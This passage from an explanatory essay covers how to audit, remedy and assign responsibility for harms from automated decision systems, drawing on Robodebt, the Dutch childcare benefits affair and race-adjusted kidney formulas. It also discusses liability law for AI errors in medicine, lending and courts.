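A different 200 files would have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Going two standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 20 percent. Across all 40,000 refusals, the software therefore wronged about 6,000 people, with a range of 4,000 to 8,000. A sample of 800 would halve the margin of error.

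This works only because every refusal had the same chance of selection. Complaints don't meet that condition, because people decide for themselves whether to complain. Here is what the agency might conclude from complaints if the software had in fact wronged exactly 6,000 people:

| | Wrongly refused people who complain | Rightly refused people who complain | Valid complaints | Implied number wronged |
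|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wronged people complain more | 600 of 6,000 | 680 of 34,000 | 47% | 18,800 |
| Wronged people complain less | 60 of 6,000 | 680 of 34,000 | 8% | 3,200 |

The case in the second row could arise if many of the wronged people had moved and never got the letter. Collecting more complaints wouldn't correct either estimate. Complaints can still reveal a fault, and a random sample can then be used to measure it.

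The audit estimates how many applicants received a wrong decision, but it doesn't identify most of them. To find them, the agency can look for what the mistakes in the sample have in common. Suppose 60 of the 200 audited applicants had irregular earnings, and 24 of the 30 mistakes were among them. About 12,000 of the 40,000 files should then involve irregular earnings, and rechecking those would find about 4,800 of the 6,000 people affected. The other 28,000 files would contain only about 1,200 mistakes, so the agency might write to those applicants and offer a review instead of reopening every file.

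The officers should also list refusals that followed the rules but seem unjust. If they only check whether the software applied the agency's rules correctly, a bad rule will pass the audit.

### Choosing a remedy

The possible remedies, from the mildest to the most severe, are:

| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | The rule is sound but entries are wrong | The errors return if nobody fixes their source |
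| Change the threshold | The predictions are sound but the balance of errors is wrong | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
| Change the target | The model predicts the wrong thing, like the health algorithm that predicted costs | A new model takes time and can have new faults |
| Add an exception | The rule fails a group that is easy to define | People just outside the definition get no help |
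| Return a class of cases to people | The software fails a group whose circumstances vary too much for a rule | Staff may be slower and no more accurate |
| Suspend the system | Serious harm is continuing and nobody knows the cause, or the decisions may be unlawful | People who depend on the system have to wait |
| Withdraw it | No workable version would be lawful or better than the alternative | The old process may have been worse |

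An organisation should usually choose the mildest remedy that removes the fault, because stopping a system can hurt the people it serves. Suppose the housing agency's software handles 1,000 applications a week. It approves 600, all correctly, and refuses 400, 60 of them wrongly. Staff can decide 250 cases a week and, for simplicity, make no mistakes.

| What the agency does | Entitled people refused each week | Entitled people joining a queue each week |
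|---|---|---|
| Leaves the software running | 60 | 0 |
| Gives staff the refusals that involve irregular earnings | 12 | 0 |
| Gives staff every refusal, irregular earnings first | 0 | about 6 |
| Suspends the software completely | 0 | 495 |

Waiting is better than a wrongful refusal, but a full suspension would leave almost 5,000 entitled people waiting for help with rent after ten weeks. Letting the software approve applications but not refuse them avoids most of this harm. This would be a poor solution if the software also wrongly approved many people, so the agency should audit a sample of approvals too.

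Convenience doesn't justify unlawful decisions. An agency that learns it has no legal basis for a debt has to stop collecting it, even if that means a long queue.

An institution that plans to withdraw a system also needs to compare it with whatever will replace it. A court that stops using a bail score goes back to relying on its judges' own predictions, which may be less accurate.

In November 2026 Australia's Treasurer confirmed a pause on letters warning employers about unpaid charges for their workers' retirement contributions, after critics compared the letters to Robodebt. The tax office responded that it had collected A$2.2 billion in such charges (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). The pause protects employers if the letters are often wrong, but some workers may wait longer for money they are owed if the letters are mostly right. An audit of 200 letters would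 be a better basis for the decision than the comparison with Robodebt.

### Robodebt

Before Robodebt, Australian officials checked about 20,000 welfare files a year for undeclared income, and they contacted recipients or employers before raising a debt. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. These figures come from the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients now had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't respond, the software averaged their income automatically. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact.

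By the end of 2016, many critics were calling the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the online system in January 2017, but it did so to improve recipients' experience of it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The pause left the averaging method in place. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law. The Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the social services department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Averaging resumed in August 2017, according to The New Daily (2024).

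Legal challenges finally ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data alone couldn't prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, five years after its officials first warned about it. The delay would probably have been shorter if the 2017 pause had come with written conditions for restarting, such as independent legal advice and a random sample of debts found to be accurate.

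Repair has taken even longer. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, and a first settlement added about A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the Attorney-General's Department announced a second settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court approved it in June 2026, and the government will pay another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments are due to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

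The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* puts the scheme's total cost at well over A$2 billion, while the government had expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion. Roughly A$1 billion of the total cost is debts the government cancelled before collecting them, so comparing the two figures overstates the loss. The Australian Public Service Commission still concluded that repair and compensation cost far more than any financial benefit from the scheme.

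### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax office checks later whether they were entitled to them. For years, the office interpreted the law so strictly that parents who couldn't prove they had paid a small part of the costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received 10,000 euros might have to repay all of it because they couldn't prove they had paid 500. The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used childminding agencies it suspected of fraud. It used a statistical risk model to help choose which applications staff checked, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

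Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation, so most individual appeals against it failed. An audit that only checked compliance with the rules would also have missed the problem. The national ombudsman had criticised the tax office in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept investigating. The court then changed its interpretation, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

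The government promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros, which let it pay many people before calculating their exact losses. By the end of 2025, it had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about 6.9 billion euros on the whole operation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of answers to parliament's lower house. About 60 percent of victims received exactly the minimum after a full assessment.

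The repair process also had errors and delays. A quick initial check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. Judges set the repair agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to handle parents' claims for losses above the basic compensation, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the state secretary. The government is therefore moving these parents to faster procedures, including one that pays standard amounts for particular kinds of loss, and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

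The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The state secretary disputes this. She says the records show only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how parents replied. She also refuses to reassess everyone, arguing that it would cause delay and uncertainty. If NRC is right, the mistakes cost at least 600 million euros. But demanding complete paperwork would have repeated the original injustice, since many parents had lost their benefits over missing documents. It makes sense to require little proof for a basic payment and more for a large claim, as the Dutch government now does when parents ask for an individual calculation.

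About 63 percent of the more than 69,000 parents who applied were recognised as victims. Like the number of complaints, this figure doesn't show what share of all parents the tax office wronged.

### The kidney waiting list

American doctors estimate kidney function from a waste product in the blood. From 1999, a widely used formula raised the result for Black patients by about 16 to 18 percent, according to ConsultantLive. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 19 got about 22 and had to become sicker before her waiting time could begin.

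Doctors and medical students had challenged the race adjustment for years before two professional bodies set up a task force in 2020. It recommended a formula without race in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based calculations in mid-2022. The ban protected new patients but did not help those whose waiting time had already started late. In December the board therefore required hospitals to backdate those patients' waiting time, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had a year from January 2023 to review their lists.

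More than 21,000 Black patients received credit for additional waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). By June 2025, 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other patients didn't change significantly, and the total number of transplants grew during the study. Moving one person up the list still moves someone else down, so the correction probably delayed transplants for some other patients, even if the effect was too small or spread out to detect.

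The correction also missed people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 gained waiting time. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died. Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some of the rest probably had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, but others may have gone without a correction because their hospital had less time to search old records.

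Still, the kidney policy had one clear advantage over the Australian and Dutch compensation schemes. Hospitals had to look for affected patients, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, so patients didn't need to know about the formula to benefit. By contrast, only about 125,000 people registered for the second Robodebt settlement, according to SBS, although The Nightly reports that about 450,000 had joined the class action. Some may not have qualified, but others probably missed the notice or didn't want to deal with the government again. In October 2026 the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). An agency that already knows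 whom it wronged can usually pay a basic amount without an application and ask for evidence only from people who claim more.

### What carries over to AI

None of these cases required advanced AI. Robodebt divided annual income by the number of fortnights, and the kidney formula multiplied a result by a constant. The Dutch tax office used a statistical model, but much of the damage came from a strict repayment rule and from officials who suspected whole groups of parents.

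The audit method works equally well for an AI system, because it compares decisions with the facts and doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Repairing its past decisions is harder. A hospital can remove the race adjustment from an old kidney result and calculate when the patient should have qualified. But retraining an AI model may change thousands of scores for reasons unrelated to the fault, so a new score doesn't show what the old one should have been. The supplier may also have replaced the version that made the decision.

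An organisation that uses AI should keep the inputs, the output and the model version for every decision, for at least as long as people can challenge it. For a language model, it should also keep the instructions and documents the model received, because the same question may produce a different answer next time. Audits should sample each major version separately, since an update may change the error rate. The organisation should test any repaired system on fresh cases, because a model that its developers adjusted until it passed the original test cases may still fail on others.

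### Warnings from inside

Officials identified Robodebt's central fault before it began. According to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, a policy director wrote in November 2014 that averaging was "flawed" because the law required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight. Two months later, another manager warned that the proposal was inaccurate and probably unlawful. Wilson, who later misled the Ombudsman, emailed her own concerns that month. But the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

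Frontline staff noticed the same fault in individual files. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", and in February 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. According to The Canberra Times, she retired a few months later, after her warnings were ignored. In July 2017, a senior tax official asked the department to stop using his office's data until it explained how it was using the data.

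In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) blames a culture that discouraged staff from reporting bad news. The Australian Public Service Commission adds that even when officials asked for assurances, too few checked whether anyone had acted on them.

In the Dutch case, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. By July 2026 she was the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage. The kidney formula's critics had an easier time because they could publish their objections in medical journals without relying on a manager to pass them on.

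Both governments had laws to protect staff who reported wrongdoing. Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act, in force since 2014, prohibited reprisals against officials who used the approved channels. It didn't cover mere disagreement with government policy, and officials could usually go public only if the internal response had been inadequate and they met several other conditions. A Dutch law of 2016 also banned retaliation, but employees generally had to prove that it had occurred until 2023, when the burden of proof moved to the employer.

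These laws could protect a person's job but couldn't make anyone act on the warning. The Royal Commission recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. A warning about software should get an answer by a fixed date from someone who has the power to pause the system and isn't responsible for the project's savings or deadlines.

A warning is easier to act on if it identifies the rule, gives a few example files and estimates how many people are affected. The person raising it may be mistaken, and checking a random sample is a quick way to find out. Checking 200 debts at an hour each would have taken five officers about a week, and the department could have done it when Taylor first wrote.

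## Establishing who answers for the outcome

Suppose a health insurer's software recommends refusing to pay for two more weeks of rehabilitation for a 78-year-old woman with a broken hip. A doctor at the insurer spends four minutes on the file and signs the refusal. The woman goes home, falls on the stairs and breaks her wrist. Her family wants to know why the insurer refused, who is at fault and who will pay for her care.

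These questions can have different answers. The insurer owes her an explanation even if the refusal was right. It may owe her money under her policy even if nobody there behaved badly. The doctor may deserve some blame, but he probably can't explain how the software works, and his employer would normally pay any damages. Australian taxpayers funded the Robodebt compensation, however much blame individual officials deserved.

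Here is a reasonable division for the people and organisations involved:

| | What they should explain | When they deserve blame | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The reasons for the decision | They ignored evidence or used the score in a way the law forbids | Not the judge, and often nobody |
| Clinician | Why they followed or rejected the recommendation | They missed something a careful colleague would have checked | The employer or a malpractice insurer |
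| Lender | The main reasons for a refusal, even if a vendor built the model | It didn't test the model, or gave false reasons | The lender, which may recover some of the money from the vendor |
| Institution using the software | Why it uses the system, who set the threshold and how it looks for errors | It gave reviewers too little time or ignored warnings | The institution |
| Developer | What the model predicts, how often it is wrong and where it shouldn't be used | It hid a fault or failed to test for one | The developer, if the product was defective or it broke a contract |

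One person's fault doesn't necessarily reduce another's. If a manager is at fault for allowing only four minutes per file, the doctor may still be just as much at fault for signing something he hadn't read. But the total compensation they pay the woman should not exceed her loss.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict it. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control through the design, and passes it to an operator who follows the manual. But a learning machine changes its own rules with experience, so eventually neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such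 machines, so society would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Suppose the insurer's model retrains itself every month on recent claims. Patients who live alone often leave the clinic early to look after a pet or a home, and the model starts to treat living alone as a sign of quick recovery. Nobody programmed this rule or knew about it when the woman's claim arrived.

One reply is that people can predict a system's error rate even when they can't predict each error. If tests show that the model is wrong in 8 of every 100 refusals, whoever launches it accepts those errors on the patients' behalf and has to justify them. Launching it untested is itself a fault. Someone also decided to let the model retrain without checking each new version. Similarly, a drunk driver may not be able to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame for driving.

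This reply works only for harm of a kind that people could have foreseen. The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, arguing that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to apply to these cases. Matthias seems right that a disaster can happen with nobody to blame, but this already happens in medicine, as when a doctor prescribes a well-tested drug and the patient dies from a reaction that nobody had recorded.

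The number of people involved often makes responsibility harder to establish than machine learning does. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In medicine, for example, a vendor may have chosen the training data, a purchasing manager trusted the vendor's tests, a committee set the threshold, and a doctor signed off on the decision. Each may have been only slightly careless, or may have reasonably assumed that someone else was checking.

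The best remedy is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. If the head of claims has to check the model's error rate every month and doesn't, it is clear who is at fault. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) argues that every medical use of AI should have an identifiable person or organisation responsible for it. Iong rejects the alternative of making the AI itself a legal person that patients could sue. The AI's owners would end up paying any fine, and the people who built or used it might escape responsibility. No country has adopted this idea.

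Somebody can be required to pay for harm even when nobody deserves blame. If a zoo's tiger escapes, the zoo may have to pay for the damage, however good the fence was, because it chose to keep a tiger.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over it, while the system's reputation survives. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

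In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to identify her as a pedestrian in its path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been watching a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. She was at fault, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber had removed the other safeguards.

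JMW Solicitors' *AI in the NHS* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that British doctors could become a "liability sink" for technological mistakes. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, the society objects to doctors automatically being held liable for tools that other people built, supplied or installed, but it doesn't want the health service to avoid AI.

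Patients want a doctor to answer for the result. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians at a Belgian hospital. "There has to be a physician behind it," one patient told them. A radiologist described being liable for a system without being able to modify or audit it. The patient's wish is reasonable if it means that a doctor should explain the diagnosis and help put things right, but it doesn't follow that the doctor deserves the blame for a hidden fault in the software.

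English courts may well hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis even if she didn't understand the AI tool behind it. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), using a tool without understanding it well enough is likely to count as evidence of carelessness. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) mentions the opposing argument that clinicians can't really be responsible for a diagnosis if they can't explain how the algorithm reached it. Treating poor understanding as evidence of carelessness seems fair to a doctor who could have ignored the tool, but much less fair to one whose hospital required her to use it and never trained her.

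### How limited choices affect responsibility

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their options. In the experiment, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

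Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than other participants did, and felt they had understood and caused less of what happened. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The developer didn't get more blame when participants had only one option, so the responsibility they didn't feel wasn't simply shifted to the developer.

Participants also made the best decisions when they had a single option, because the AI had removed the wrong options. Their decisions were not clearly better with two or four options than with six. So the drone was safest when the human contributed least. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejecting them couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice.

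The study measured how responsible people felt in a simulation with no real consequences, which isn't the same as how much responsibility they deserved. An employer could misuse the result by adding a second button so that staff feel responsible for decisions they can't really influence. If the insurer's doctor can only confirm a refusal or send it to a queue that nobody reads, he can't change the outcome.

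### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a stricter standard with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

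"System" here includes the staff and their rules as well as the software. One relevant fact in the woman's case is that she lives alone at the top of a flight of stairs. The insurer can test the tracking condition by sending her file through the whole process twice, once with the stairs and once with a ground-floor flat and a daughter who lives with her. If both versions end in refusal after 16 days, nothing in the process responds to whether she will be safe at home. The software doesn't need data on stairs if the doctor has time to ask about them.

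The tracing condition can be hard to meet. The doctor knows he is refusing care but doesn't know what the software predicts. The vendor's engineer understands the prediction but may think the insurer uses it only to plan discharges. The head of claims could meet the condition if she has read the test results, has approved this use of the software, and accepts that patients may blame her for it. If nobody meets the condition, the refusal lacks meaningful human control even though a doctor signed it.

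Both conditions are somewhat vague. An insurer's process could respond perfectly to the insurer's wish to save money, so someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. A company can also name a responsible person who has no power. One way to check is to ask whether the head of claims can suspend the software without anyone's permission, and what would happen to her if she did.

### How jurors and medical experts judge an override

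A clinician who overrides software for moral reasons may worry about being sued. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested how people would judge such a doctor. The final sample, surveyed in 2023 and 2024, had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. American malpractice cases usually go to a lay jury, while German courts rely heavily on a judge-appointed medical expert. The researchers therefore asked the lay participants to imagine being jurors and the physicians to imagine being experts.

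Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

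| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject advice that matched standard care than to accept it. When the advice was nonstandard, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, and the study could rule out a medium-sized or larger difference.

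The middle two rows are the most revealing because in both the doctor gave a nonstandard dose that harmed the patient. American adults and German physicians judged the doctor less harshly if the AI had recommended that dose. This difference resembles the extra penalty for defying advice in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. German adults made no clear distinction.

For a clinician with a moral objection, the legal risk therefore seems to depend on what standard care is. The experiment suggests that the psychiatrist who discharged a patient against the software's recommendation would look no worse for rejecting it than for accepting it if most psychiatrists would also have discharged her. If most would have detained her, his position is the weakest in the table because he went against both the software and his colleagues. Even then, the average rating was above the midpoint of 4.

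However, the experiment tested a choice of dose, and the patient's wishes played no part in it. Respecting a competent patient's refusal is usually part of good care, and the law often requires it. A psychiatrist who records that the patient understood the risk and refused admission should have a much better defence than one who records only that detention felt wrong. Jurors might also be less forgiving of a doctor who seemed to be imposing personal values. The study can't settle this, and it measured how reasonable the decision seemed to people, not verdicts or damages.

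### Negligence claims in England

English courts decide whether a doctor was negligent by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and whether that opinion stands up to logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded English law can already resolve most such disputes.

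As Clyde & Co explain, a doctor could be negligent for relying on AI without proper oversight, but also for failing to use it. A radiologist might have to justify ignoring a tool that is good at finding tumours. An NHS trust probably can't escape liability by arguing that its software was defective, because it can't hand over its duty of care to a supplier. It can try to recover any damages from the developer afterwards.

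A patient harmed by an AI's mistake will find it hardest to get compensation if her doctor's reliance on the AI was reasonable. Her claim against the doctor may fail, and she would then have to claim against the developer. But the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee, and England's product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't suit software well. It may cover a scanner with AI built in but not a chatbot. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product.

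Few cases about AI harm had reached the English courts when the Taskforce published its statement, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, says the courts have not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. It expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the developer and wants hospitals to report possible claims early.

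Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* describes *Cork v Smith*, in which an AI tool invented a legal provision and laid it out like an extract from legislation. The tool's answer also included a warning to check the wording against the real rules. A law firm that relied on such an answer and lost a negligence claim would find it hard to pass the cost on to the developer.

### Judges and lenders

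American judges cannot be held liable for damages over their judicial acts unless they had no jurisdiction at all, and English judges have similar protection. This is because a judge who could lose a house over a bail decision would decide with that in mind. A defendant whom a judge needlessly jails because of a risk score can appeal or ask for a new hearing, but usually gets no money. Germany generally compensates people for pretrial detention if a court later acquits them, even if no one was at fault. A court that uses risk scores knows it will jail some people needlessly, so there is a good case for other countries to adopt the same rule.

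Suing the developer of a score is difficult too. New Jersey scored a man with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and released him before trial. He was accused of killing Christian Rodgers days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the philanthropy that created the PSA. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the PSA wasn't a "product" under the state's product liability law.

A lender that buys a model keeps its legal duties. An applicant who wins a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages from the lender, whoever wrote the software. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling means a credit bureau may also have to answer for its score.

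A contract can shift the cost of a faulty model to the vendor, but often only part of it. If a lender has to pay 2 million euros because of the model and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of 50,000 euros, the lender bears the remaining 1.95 million. The lender should look for such a cap before buying, since a vendor that accepts only a token share of the risk may have little confidence in its product. Insurers that rely on software can likewise face claims over their own promises to customers, as in the nH Predict lawsuit.

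### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put a revised product liability directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. Software now counts as a product, and EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* confirms that AI providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

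An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that anyone was negligent, as a lawyer explains in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. Because this can still be hard with complex software, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. When judging whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by pointing out that the model learned the harmful rule on its own. This closes much of Matthias's gap where compensation is concerned.

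The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out to companies selling AI agents. A patient poisoned because of faulty dosing software could claim under the directive. A plumber who lost a contract because he was refused a loan over a faulty credit score would have to rely on data protection, consumer or discrimination law instead.

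In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough. The AI Act is a weak substitute for liability rules because it lets regulators fine companies but doesn't give the people those companies harm a right to compensation.

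### A record that makes responsibility traceable

None of these questions is easy to answer a year later if the file contains only a result and a signature. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tool and version they used, how staff considered its output, and why they followed or overrode it. Clyde & Co add the prompt that a clinician gave a chatbot. For the refused rehabilitation claim, a full record might look like this:

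| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused 14 more days of rehabilitation on March 3 |
| Software | Recovery model, version 4.2, with a copy of the data it used |
| Output | Predicted discharge after 16 days and recommended refusal |
| Threshold | Recommend refusal once the predicted date has passed. Claims committee approved this in January |
| Reviewer | Dr Shah, who had 4 minutes and could approve up to 14 days alone |
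| Facts checked | Read the physiotherapy notes. Didn't ask about stairs or help at home |
| Reason | Followed the recommendation because she could walk 20 metres with a frame |
| Objections | Dr Shah thinks the threshold is too strict for people who live alone. Sent to the committee |
| Person answerable for the system | Head of claims, who can suspend it |
| Appeal | Letter sent on March 3, with the deadline and a telephone number |

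Software can fill in most of the record, so the reviewer only has to write the facts, the reason and any objection. The entries for the threshold, the time available and the person answerable for the system protect the reviewer. Without them, the record would show that the doctor didn't ask about the stairs, but not that the manager gave him four minutes.

A missing record can be worse for a hospital than an unfavourable one, even though staff may prefer to write as little as possible in case a patient's lawyer uses the record against them. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, a 2010 case about a seaman's hearing loss. His employer had never measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that where an employer's own breach of duty has left a gap in the evidence, judges should view the claimant's evidence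 benevolently. Courts might view a patient's evidence the same way if a hospital failed to keep a record of its AI's output.

An institution can test its records by asking someone from another department to work out from ten old files who chose the threshold, what the reviewer knew and who could have stopped each decision. If that person can find only the reviewer's name, the institution has built a "moral crumple zone", in which the reviewer takes the blame for a decision they had little control over. It should fix this before the next complaint.
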